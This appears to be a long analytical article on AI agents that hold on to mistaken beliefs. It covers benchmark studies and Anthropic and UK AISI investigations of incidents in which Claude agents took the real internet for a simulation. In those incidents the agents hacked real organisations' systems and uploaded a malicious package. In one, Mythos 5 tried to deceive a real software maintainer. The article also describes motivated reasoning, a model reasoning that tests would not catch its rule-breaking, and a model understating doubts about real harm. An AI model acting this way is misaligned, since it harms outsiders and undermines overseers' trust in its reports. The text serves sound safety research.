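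Some of these failures happened after the agent had the evidence it needed. One agent reconstructed the correct timestamps for a live broadcast and used them in its next tool call, but then made up its own definition of the "opening warm-up" and picked the wrong comment. Others used the corrected information about a user but added unsupported claims.

Agents also didn't recover more often from the types of error they noticed more often. They noticed shifted numbers most often, in 34% of runs, but completed only 22% of those tasks. When the wrong value was a similar but different real entity, they noticed in 26% of runs and completed 51% of the tasks.

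An agent may also change course without noticing that something went wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compares reasoning models with sibling models trained only to follow instructions. After a fault, the reasoning models changed their next action more often than their siblings did, but they treated fewer results as problems and recovered no more often. Across the study, noticing was only modestly associated with recovery, and the association was weaker among runs of the same model.

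Agents recovered in 87.5% of runs in one experiment with corrupted results but lost about half of their successes in the other. The experiments used different models, tasks and scoring methods, but much of the gap may come from how many other routes lead to the right answer. A fact from Wikipedia appears in many documents and probably in the training data, whereas the value in the shopping workflow has one source, and the agent must think to go back to it. An agent's belief about its own situation is more like the shopping value, because the shop agent can't tell from its training whether this particular shop is real.

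### What a final score rewards

An agent can also get full credit for ignoring the evidence. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 was asked which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a dataset from human tendon. The researchers had deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that it was missing, answered PECAM1 anyway because it was "the only option left", and received full credit.

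Zhang and Li systematically varied the evidence for 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they made one version of the data that left the evidence intact, one that removed it, and one that reversed it so that the data pointed to a different option. They confirmed every change with a statistic they had chosen in advance. The task and the wording of the question stayed the same.

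Three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with intact data and 83% correctly with no data. When the researchers removed the evidence, the agents said in only 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. When the researchers reversed the evidence, the agents followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

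Keeping the original answer can be reasonable. PECAM1 is a well-known marker of endothelial cells, so someone who knows this has good reason to doubt a dataset in which a muscle gene appears to mark them instead. An agent forced to choose among four options should also pick the most likely one, even without data. Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the original answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict. Agents were also only slightly more willing to follow reversals that were biologically unremarkable, such as a change in the proportions of cell types (67%).

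Prior knowledge appears to be the main obstacle. On ten questions about genes, the researchers replaced every gene name with a meaningless code so the agents could not use what they knew about the genes. The share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently read the data well enough, but often gave more weight to what they already knew.

Zhang and Li tested whether agents' correct answers depended on the data. They counted a correct answer only if the agent also changed its answer or reported the problem when the evidence disappeared, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. On this measure the Claude models fell from 95% to 41%, and their ranking changed. Sonnet 5 had answered every question correctly but scored 31%, while Haiku 4.5, the least accurate at 87%, scored 56%. Part of Haiku's lead came from cases where the evidence disappeared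 and it changed its answer without explaining why. The exact ranking is uncertain because there were only 18 questions.

The benchmark kept its original answer key after a reversal, so nearly nine times in ten, a run that followed the new data scored lower than one that ignored it. Language model judges that read the agent's analysis and graded it against the same key did no better. When the researchers told the judges that matching the key was not enough, the judges usually preferred the run that had followed the data.

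Each agent also had to state whether the data supported its conclusion. After a reversal, agents that followed the new evidence claimed full support in 84% of runs. Agents that kept their original answer claimed it in only 13%, so in most runs they acknowledged, when required to say, that the data did not fully support their answer.

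## Claude agents that took the real internet for a simulation

Researchers planted the contradictions in most of the experiments so far, but those in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July and September 2026 were unplanned. The company had told Claude agents that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the agents were online. They read results from the real internet over many hours, and they broke into real organisations' systems, which they treated as part of an exercise.

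### What each agent got wrong

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which test how well a model can hack. The agent gets a fictional scenario and a target machine, and has to find a hidden piece of information called the flag. One outside company built all the exercises, and a misconfiguration left the internet connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first account of the events, reports that the prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

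| Model | Runs | Mistaken belief | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | The internet it had reached was simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | The internet was a sealed replica, and nearby machines were targets for other competitors | It recognised a real company and stopped attacking it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company was part of the exercise, so attacking it was allowed | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
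| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Other organisations' machines belonged to the exercise | It used up its token allowance |

Only the first two models took the internet for a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real, but it never stopped for that reason. It inferred that it had permission because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target and the company's website was reachable from the exercise network. It almost never questioned that inference. The early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated either, but 87% of its passages of reasoning treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise, and only 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else.

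Mythos 5 suspected the truth early on, when it tried to register with PyPI, a public library of software packages, and remarked that the site's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". At the next step it reasoned that uploading its harmful package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was probably in a simulation after all. It gave two reasons: it did not recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and the systems showed the year as 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had made the same mistake about the date when it took real news for a test.

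Mythos 5 never seriously reconsidered whether the internet was real. It eventually uploaded the package, and when 15 real systems installed it, the agent took them for scripted actors in the exercise. It also never tested the question systematically, so it failed both to seek evidence and to weigh the evidence it had. The research model did run such tests and wrote about 50,000 tokens of reasoning on the question, but it misread the results.

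### Showing the same evidence to a fresh instance

In their central test, Anthropic's researchers checked whether the models could recognise the evidence at all. They showed each tool result from the Mythos 5 incident by itself to a fresh instance of the model, which had not seen the earlier transcript, and asked whether it was evidence of a real system or a simulated one. They then compared the answers with what Mythos 5 had written about the results during the run. They did the same for the research model, using only the evidence from when it was debating whether the internet was real.

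| Judgement of the tool results | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh instances: real | 79% | 66% |
| During the run: real | 1% | 31% |
| During the run: ambiguous | not reported | 24% |
| During the run: simulated | 72% | 38% |
| During the run: no view given | 27% | 7% |

The 1% for Mythos 5 is only three remarks out of roughly 270 results. The whole run had about 1,880 actions, so the percentages probably describe only part of it. Even so, the gap is very large. A fresh instance has the same weights as the agent in the incident, so Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system, and something in the transcript caused the gap.

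The agents and the fresh instances could have had a good reason to disagree, because the fresh instances had not read that the environment was sealed. Suppose a result is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. An instance that starts with even odds should then give "real" a probability of 75%. An agent that starts at 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, because its instructions said so, should give it about 3%. Both would be reasoning correctly, even though they would disagree about every such result.

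This defence works only if the fresh instances were judging how likely the system was to be real. If they were judging whether a single result was evidence for a real system or a simulation, the starting odds should not have mattered, and the disagreement is harder to excuse. Anthropic describes the test both ways, saying that it asked what each result was evidence of and that the instances labelled most results as likely products of real systems.

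Showing a fresh instance one result at a time also makes a difference, because the instance meets each detail as if it were the first. An agent that has already accepted that it is in a faithful replica has no reason to be surprised by the next realistic detail. In the invented shop, for example, a faithful replica would account for ten observations as easily as one. A test of single results cannot measure whether the agent accepted the replica too readily at the start, which was its mistake, if it made one.

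The fresh instances were also asked whether each result looked real, which nobody had asked the original agent. Mythos 5 was trying to finish a task and had no particular reason to comment on this, so the 27% of results on which it gave no view are weak evidence of bias. Some of the 72% may be weak evidence too. An agent that writes "the simulated payment page" may be reusing a name it settled on long before, much as the shop agent wrote "simulated shop" in its notes, without judging the page at all. That habit is a sign of premature closure, but it differs from misreading the page.

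The research model is the fairer comparison, because it was debating the same question that the fresh instances answered. Its gap was 35 percentage points, compared with 78 for Mythos 5, and Anthropic attributes part of that difference to the debate. Its evidence was also mixed. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public file store was missing, and some replies arrived faster than their route seemed to allow. A fresh instance that saw only a fast reply might not have known about the route, so the research model's context could have justified reading some of the evidence the opposite way.

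When Anthropic replayed the debate, the research model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time, so the original mistake was not a rare outcome. But because the replays included the instruction and all the earlier work, a strong and reasonable starting belief could have produced the same rate.

Two additions would make the test much more informative. Researchers could show fresh instances results from an exercise that really is sealed, for which Anthropic reports no figure. Designers try to make such exercises realistic, and if fresh instances called 70% of those results real too, the 79% would mean little. Researchers could also give a fresh instance the original instruction and all the results in order, without the agent's own reasoning, and ask how likely it is that the internet is real. If it concluded that the internet was real, the instruction could not explain the agent's error,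 which would have to come from what the agent had written and done along the way.

### Anchoring on the instruction

The simplest explanation is that the agents gave too much weight to Anthropic's statement that they had no internet access. The statement was false, but it came from a normally reliable source, and they interpreted everything afterwards as if it were true. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) accepts that the statement may have contributed. It now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", so that an agent that finds the connection open still has a rule to follow and hasn't been given a false belief.

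A separate incident suggests that this is not the full explanation. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos 5 had acted against real people during one of the institute's exercises. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute had not told the models to stay off the internet. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to trick the maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code. It called the people it was deceiving "personas", although they were real and had nothing to do with the exercise.

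The internet was intentionally available, so a false claim about being offline probably didn't cause that mistake. But the model was still in an exercise with a simulated network, so it had some reason to expect simulated people.

The four original incidents also suggest that the instruction saying the models were offline did not alone determine what they came to believe. All of them had read it, but the early Opus 4.6 never concluded that the internet was simulated, and Opus 4.7 openly called its target real. The comparison is rough because these were different models in different exercises.

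Anchoring also doesn't explain how Mythos 5's beliefs changed. Its doubts about being in a simulation were strongest near the beginning, and for most of the run it became less likely to admit, when asked, that it might be affecting real systems. If it had only been anchored, it should have slowly become more willing to think it was online as the signs accumulated. Its behaviour looks more like that of the physicians who read neutral findings as support for their favoured diagnosis, or of an agent that considered the question settled.

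### Reasoning bent toward finishing the task

In September Anthropic settled on a less innocent explanation, which it calls biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the institute reached a similar view of their own incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They call it motivated reasoning and think the most likely motive was completing the assigned task.

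The agents' mistaken beliefs had little in common except that each made it seem acceptable to continue, which supports this explanation. One agent decided that the whole internet was fake. Another accepted that a company was real but assumed it had agreed to take part, and a third assumed that strangers' machines belonged to the exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues asked several models whether the maintainer in their incident was real, and listed 15 types of justification that they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file, so it is about equally likely to be there whether the maintainer is a human or an AI. Every invalid justification they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer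 was simulated. If these were ordinary reasoning errors, some should have supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid justifications than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

The researchers knew that the maintainer was real when they drew up the list. Like the physicians who reviewed a diagnosis they believed to be wrong, they may have noticed bad arguments against the truth more readily than bad arguments for it. Järviniemi and colleagues published the full list with explanations, which at least allows others to disagree.

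An agent may distort evidence to fit its first belief even without a motive. The physicians who distorted neutral findings had nothing to gain from being right. In the Mythos 5 and research model incidents, the first belief was also the convenient one, so attachment to a first impression and eagerness to finish would lead to the same errors. Researchers could separate the two by telling an agent that a practice system is live, so that its first belief gets in the way of the task. Attachment to the first impression would make the agent keep treating the system as live and hold back, while eagerness to finish would soon lead it to find reasons to call the system a simulation.

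Nobody has reported that experiment, but some of the evidence favours convenience as the explanation. Opus 4.7 had not been told that the real company was taking part, so it was not defending a belief from its instructions. Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's reinforcement learning for cases where the model recognised a constraint and argued its way around it. An automated classifier flagged 2.0% of episodes late in training. In 42.1% of the flagged episodes across training, the model reasoned in effect that the tests would not check whether it had broken the rule. In such cases, the model had no first impression to protect. These cases were much milder than the incidents, though, and Anthropic is unsure how closely the two are related.

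The exercises created some of the pressure to continue. The research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, so neither could complete its task as intended. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the software running the test prevented it. When Anthropic replayed the other incident with an added instruction allowing the research model to quit without penalty, the model quit every time soon after losing its target. An agent that readily stops when it can does not seem determined to succeed no matter what, although it may still reason badly when it sees no way to stop.

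### A reasonable expectation after simulated training

Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations or do not let the model interact with the real world, so its models may also lean towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. This is a sensible starting assumption in a hacking exercise, because most such tests at Anthropic have no internet connection and an agent that assumed it was offline would nearly always be right.

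Anthropic found the same reasoning in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, where the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation. In one case it considered paying for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, noted that this might be financial misuse, and went ahead because it believed, correctly, that it was in a sandbox (a closed test environment). Many of these episodes came from faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable, much like the exercises in two of the incidents.

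The details fit this explanation less well. In certain computer tasks, the rate of such excuses fell from 0.65% of episodes to 0.14% during Mythos 5's training. Late in the training of Claude Opus 5, a newer model that behaves better in Anthropic's tests, the rate was 0.21%. If these episodes had taught Mythos 5 to dismiss the real internet, we would expect Opus 5 to have learned to do so at least as well.

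A more serious difficulty for the training explanation is that the fresh instances had exactly the same training as the agent in the incident, yet judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. A general expectation of simulations would have affected both. Training can explain the gap only if a hacking exercise triggers the expectation and a single result shown by itself does not. That is possible, and training and the instruction would then be parts of the same explanation.

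Having good reason to expect a simulation would excuse an agent's belief but not its conduct, because a mistake could do so much harm. Even in July, when Anthropic thought the mistake understandable, it wrote that Mythos 5 had gone to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

### Statements that did not match internal belief

Mythos 5 may have had doubts that it did not express. To look for them, Anthropic paused the transcript at various points and asked the model whether its actions might cause real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read.

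Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model holds back such concerns when it communicates with people, but notes that the effect is not large. The promise of privacy may also have suggested to the model that the questioner expected a confession. Even in private, 73% of the model's answers did not acknowledge possible harm. If Mythos 5 had secretly been confident that it was on the real internet, the effect would probably have been larger, unless the model did not believe the promise.

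The researchers then examined the model's activations with two tools. One measures how closely an activation resembles those that typically come before a particular word. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, activations associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control, even though the sentences contained no hedging. The other tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a short written explanation. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation (19%), the explanation indicated that something was real.

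Both results are weak, as Anthropic acknowledges. The difference in the first is small. The tool used for the second can produce false explanations, and Anthropic does not report how often it produces "real" when a model is in an actual simulation. A page that looks exactly like a real payment page might well lead the tool to mention one, whatever the model believes. Even a true signal would show only that the activations contained information about realism. The model may not have used it, just as the small model in the text maze did not use information that probes found in it.

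In some of the answers where Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, the second tool described the model as building a justification for continuing. It did so consistently in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%). But the model was writing out an argument that its situation was simulated, so the description may just summarise the text. In the research model's reasoning during the incident, the tools found no sign that the model believed, without saying so, that its surroundings were real. They did find signs of rationalisation at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real.

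Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading, so deliberate deception is the least supported possibility. A milder version, in which the model overstated its confidence, fits both the private notes and the traces of hedging.

These explanations all concern what the agent believed, but doubt alone did little to change what Mythos 5 did. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the internet look more real, the model wrote more often that the internet might be real but was about as likely to continue. It did not usually stop until the researchers added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet. The agent's willingness to act while unsure therefore mattered as well as its false belief. Opus 4.7 responded to a different cue, attacking far less when there were clear signs that it lacked permission.

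### How Anthropic changed its view

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). It called the belief that the environment was simulated "arguably reasonable", and pointed out that its most recent model had stopped once it realised a target was real. By 31 August it had named two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and recklessness, but still listed the false instruction and the shared company name as contributing causes. It said it had not yet established to what extent the models knew they were online.

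The September assessment of the same events is considerably harsher than July's, above all on Mythos 5. The July account relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning, and the September one added the fresh instances, edited transcripts and interpretability tools. One of the new results also undermined July's most hopeful observation, that the research model had stopped after recognising a real company. When Anthropic reran it from the point of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

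Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give its account of its reasoning, so an outside judgement would be valuable. The company has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, giving it access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, with the option to extend. By early December 2026, METR had published no findings on the four incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from October, gives METR's view of a different document, the risk report, and is based only on that report. The closest thing to an independent check so far is the work of Järviniemi and colleagues, which concerns a separate incident and involved close cooperation with Anthropic.

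### Repeating the incidents in simulation

Seven runs are too few to show how often a model behaves this way. Anthropic therefore built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The table shows results for four models tested in both sets of exercises.

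| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 did worst in both tests by a wide margin. The two tests produced very different rates for the newer models, which shows how much the rates depend on the set-up. Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, and an AI system running its exercises tried to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of the institute's runs, although in 89% it had stated that its tool results were fabricated.

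The replications are hard to interpret mainly because they really were simulated, so a model that concluded its situation was fake was correct, unlike in the original incidents. In every run of Anthropic's exercises in which a Claude model did severe harm, it had treated the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 considered the whole environment simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it believed the infrastructure was real but took the people or companies it met for bots or actors. Some of these conclusions may also have been well founded, since another AI system wrote the messages from supposed humans, and the messages may have sounded AI-written.

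A model that concludes less often that these exercises are simulated is therefore more cautious, but not more accurate. Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 and were also less likely to do severe harm when they did. The second difference is more reassuring, because a model that behaves well even when it believes it is in a simulation will do less damage when that belief is wrong.

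The institute's exercises suffer less from this problem. Except for GPT-6 Astra, every model's reasoning described the internet services as real more often than as simulated. But while a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may be more willing to do harm, Järviniemi and colleagues point out that one that thinks its conduct is being tested may behave unusually well. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. The newer models' low rates of harmful behaviour might therefore reflect better conduct or a better ability to recognise tests, and the researchers could not tell which.

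An agent can reach a true conclusion by a bad argument, so scoring its reasoning instead of its conclusion avoids part of the problem. Anthropic ran its models through 12 simulated scenarios, five times each, and had another model grade how biased their reasoning was, from 1 (best) to 10. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, slightly better than the older Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and clearly better than Opus 4.6. But Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of the capture-the-flag runs, compared with 21% for Opus 4.6, so biased reasoning alone does not explain how badly it behaved. Mythos 5 was also more capable than the older Opus models and more willing to press on, so the same quality of reasoning could lead to much more harm.

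## How an agent's earlier steps sustain a mistaken belief

At every step of a task, an agent's model rereads the transcript, including the agent's own earlier reasoning, actions and notes. It therefore sees an early mistake again at each step and can treat it as evidence. If the observations behind a conclusion are still in the context window, the conclusion adds no evidence, so its likelihood ratio should be 1. Suppose the shop agent instead treats five of its own notes about the "simulated shop" as fresh evidence, each three times as likely in a simulation as in a real shop. Its odds in favour of a simulation rise from 99:1 to about 24,000:1, although it has learned nothing new. Ten independent signs of a real shop, each three times as likely in a real shop as in a simulation, would then raise the probability that the shop is real to only 71%, compared with 99.8% if the agent had not counted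 its notes.

An agent can also have good reason to rely on its notes. Once a summary has replaced part of the transcript, a note may be the only record of what the agent saw. The agent should then give the note as much weight as the lost evidence, but a note that says only "simulated shop" doesn't show how strong that evidence was.

### Repeating earlier errors

In the simplest experiments on this effect, reported in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models looked up numbers in a dictionary and kept a running total over many turns. The task didn't involve an agent's surroundings. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarizes the results: accuracy fell as the task went on, and errors already in the transcript caused further errors, whatever the size of the model. Researchers call this self-conditioning, and it disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.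 Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns also reduced it, but that works only for tasks that don't depend on older information. An agent that dropped its early steps to remove a mistaken belief might also lose the evidence against that belief.

Models also tend to repeat the particular mistake they have seen. *Pigeonholing* (2026) describes tests of seven open-weight models on difficult multiple-choice questions, with wrong answers already in the conversation. When the models answered incorrectly, they repeated one of those wrong answers more than 75% of the time. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, even an incorrect one.

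### Answering early in a conversation

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied how models recover from an early mistake. They split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. In one complete instruction, the user asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the numbers later.

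The 15 models scored 39% lower on average in the split conversations than with the complete instructions. When they received the same pieces together in one list, they kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instructions had lost little information. In a further test with GPT-4o, the user ended the split conversation by repeating all the pieces in one message. The model scored 76.6 out of 100, compared with 90.9 when it received the pieces only as a single list. The earlier conversation, including the model's own replies, must account for most of the difference.

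Models that answered early did worst, averaging 30.9 on the coding and maths tasks when they first offered a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Laban and colleagues think that early answers contain guesses about missing details, which the model then fails to drop when the user supplies the real ones. Consistent with this, even correct programs were 27% longer when the instructions were split across turns than when they were given all at once. The comparison by timing is less conclusive than it looks, because the models chose when to answer and a correct answer ended the conversation. If the researchers counted only the turns that took place, a correct first answer would always fall in the last fifth.

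Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a gap between what the user means and what the model understands, rather than a lack of ability. A user who asks a vague question without saying that more is coming may well want an immediate answer. This could explain why models answer early, but it explains less well why GPT-4o still did worse once it had the full list.

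Newer models still have the problem, to very different degrees. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that at least one model kept nearly all of its performance when it answered split questions using retrieved documents. By contrast, *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) reports that in eight-turn coding conversations, six models broke something that had worked before in 40% to 73% of tasks, and later turns rarely repaired the damage.

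In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed 2,973 split conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, to measure how much of the loss comes from a model's own replies. They kept the user's messages and replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged". Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The earlier replies therefore did little net harm, perhaps because many also contained useful work.

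A single bad reply could have a much larger effect. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone badly, replaced one reply at a time, and let the model continue from there. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. With about six attempts per conversation, some of the improvements would have come from chance. But in a control with one of the models, Qwen3-14B, replacing a reply helped more than rerunning the conversation.

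### Attachment to one's own answer

A model might rely on its earlier text simply because the text is there, or it might give that text extra weight because it wrote it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, a study from Google DeepMind and University College London, separated these two explanations. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then gave it the answer and accuracy of a fictitious second model, whose advice they could vary freely, and let Gemma change its answer. In some trials Gemma could see its first answer, and in others the researchers replaced that answer with "xx".

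Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice contradicted the first answer, Gemma changed its answer in 85.0% of trials with the first answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. With no advice, Gemma's confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly when the answer was hidden, but was about 21 percentage points too high when it was visible.

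The effect vanished when the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model of similar size. A good reasoner would give more weight to another model's answer, which is new evidence, than to its own, which only repeats a judgement it can make again. In a separate task, Gemma had to pick the even number out of two. When the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one, Gemma changed that answer in 74.5% of trials, so copying alone does not explain the effect either.

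Gemma also overreacted to contradiction. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, while supporting advice changed it only slightly too much. Kumaran and colleagues therefore found no confirmation bias, but they found that GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to stick to their first answers. Newer models may behave differently.

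An agent's response to a contradiction may depend heavily on how explicit the contradiction is. The advice in this experiment stated that the other answer was right, whereas the shop agent has to infer that a valid tracking number counts against its notes.

### False facts in an agent's notes

Agents on long tasks often keep written goals and summaries, so one mistake can enter the context in several places. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that became fixated on tea while playing the video game Pokémon Blue. The game has no such item, but in its later remakes the player has to bring tea to a thirsty guard who blocks the way.

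Google calls the worst form of this problem "context poisoning". When false statements about the game entered the goals and summary of an agent playing Pokémon, they could take a very long time to undo, and the agent might pursue impossible goals. It sometimes adopted a strategy of letting all its Pokémon faint.

According to *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), the software summarised the agent's actions every 100 turns, and every 25 turns a second instance of Gemini acted as a critic, reading the same context and trying to point out errors. Google attributes some of the fixations to this critic. Because it read the same context as the agent, it may have accepted the agent's false notes as readily as the agent did.

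The Pokémon account gives no figures, and the notes may not be the only reason the agent's mistaken belief about the tea persisted. The idea probably came from training, so the model could have produced it again even if the notes hadn't mentioned it. In a second run, the developers told the agent to play as a newcomer and disregard what it already knew about the game, partly to prevent such errors.

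### How Mythos 5's doubts faded

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about agents' beliefs about their situation. Researchers paused Mythos 5's transcript at later and later points and tracked how its answers about possible real-world harm changed. They also marked the two points where a summary had replaced older parts of the transcript.

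| Point in the run of about 1,880 actions | Answers that acknowledged possible real-world effects |
|---|---|
| Soon after it decided to upload the harmful package (about action 70) | 88% at the peak |
| Until about action 170 | Around 60% |
| Action 250 | About 15% |
| From there to the first summary (about action 870) | 5% to 25% |
| Between the two summaries, including the upload itself | Near zero |
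| Just after the second summary (about action 1,690) | About 40% |
| Rest of the run | Around 30% |

Most of the decline happened long before the first summary, while the agent was trying to sign up with real email providers. The evidence it saw there probably did not justify the decline, since fresh instances judged most of the run's tool results to be real. The agent's own accumulating remarks about a simulation may plausibly have caused it. To confirm this, researchers would have to remove those remarks, keep the tool results, and ask again.

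The summaries moved the answers in opposite directions. A summary adds no new observations, so the sudden changes probably came from what each summary kept and left out. Summarising can therefore weaken a mistaken belief as well as strengthen it, and two summaries in one transcript are too few to show which is more common.

Mythos 5 also tended to withdraw its doubts when questioned. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it replied that the environment was certainly simulated, and it stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it gave a 5% probability that its target was real, then called the figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2% at most. Under the harms assumed in the shop example, an agent should stop if the probability is about 2% or higher, so such a revision could remove its reason to stop.

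### A reminder that wears off

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 carried on mainly because it had already started. To test this, the researchers replayed the run from points near its harmful actions. They inserted a user message limiting the scope to systems named in the task, and varied how many of the model's turns followed the message.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
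|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. But the reminder is an instruction rather than evidence, so its fading effect is little direct evidence of what the model believed. Instructions may also have less effect the further back they are, whatever comes in between. If the intervening turns came from the original run, they also showed the model carrying on as though it had already decided to ignore the reminder. Filling the gap with three turns of harmless work would help separate these explanations. The rates are all multiples of 5%, so each may be based on as few as 20 replays, in which case the difference between 45% and 40% is a single replay.

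The same earlier steps affect some models more than others. When several Claude models continued the Mythos 5 transcript from just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never went ahead on the next turn, whereas Mythos 5 did so about 77% of the time. On the research model's transcript, though, Opus 5 nearly always went ahead. These comparisons may make the other models look better than they are, because they were continuing text they had not written. If they tend to stick to their own answers, as Gemma does, they might have been less likely to abandon a plan of their own.

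### Changing what the agent believes or what it does

The researchers also edited the evidence. For Mythos 5, they added signs that the system was real or simulated, such as security certificates, at two early points and let the model continue for five turns. For Opus 4.7, they varied the signs that the company was real and the signs that access was forbidden. For the research model, they started from the moment it recognised a real company and either changed the company's details or wrote a sentence into the model's reasoning.

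The table shows how often each model carried on. For Mythos 5, the rows for the unedited transcript and the signs of a real system come from the later of the two points, just before it committed to the upload. The rates can't be compared between models, because "carrying on" meant acting outside the exercise for Mythos 5, making any contact with the real company's system for Opus 4.7, and failing to back off within ten actions for the research model.

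| Model | What the researchers added or changed | Replays in which it carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs of a real system | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A statement that the host was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record for a years-old business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
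| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note forbidding access | 0% |
| Research model | Nothing | 94.5% |
| Research model | Details that made the company look fake | 100% |
| Research model | A neutral sentence in its reasoning | 86% |
| Research model | A sentence saying that the situation was real | 0% |

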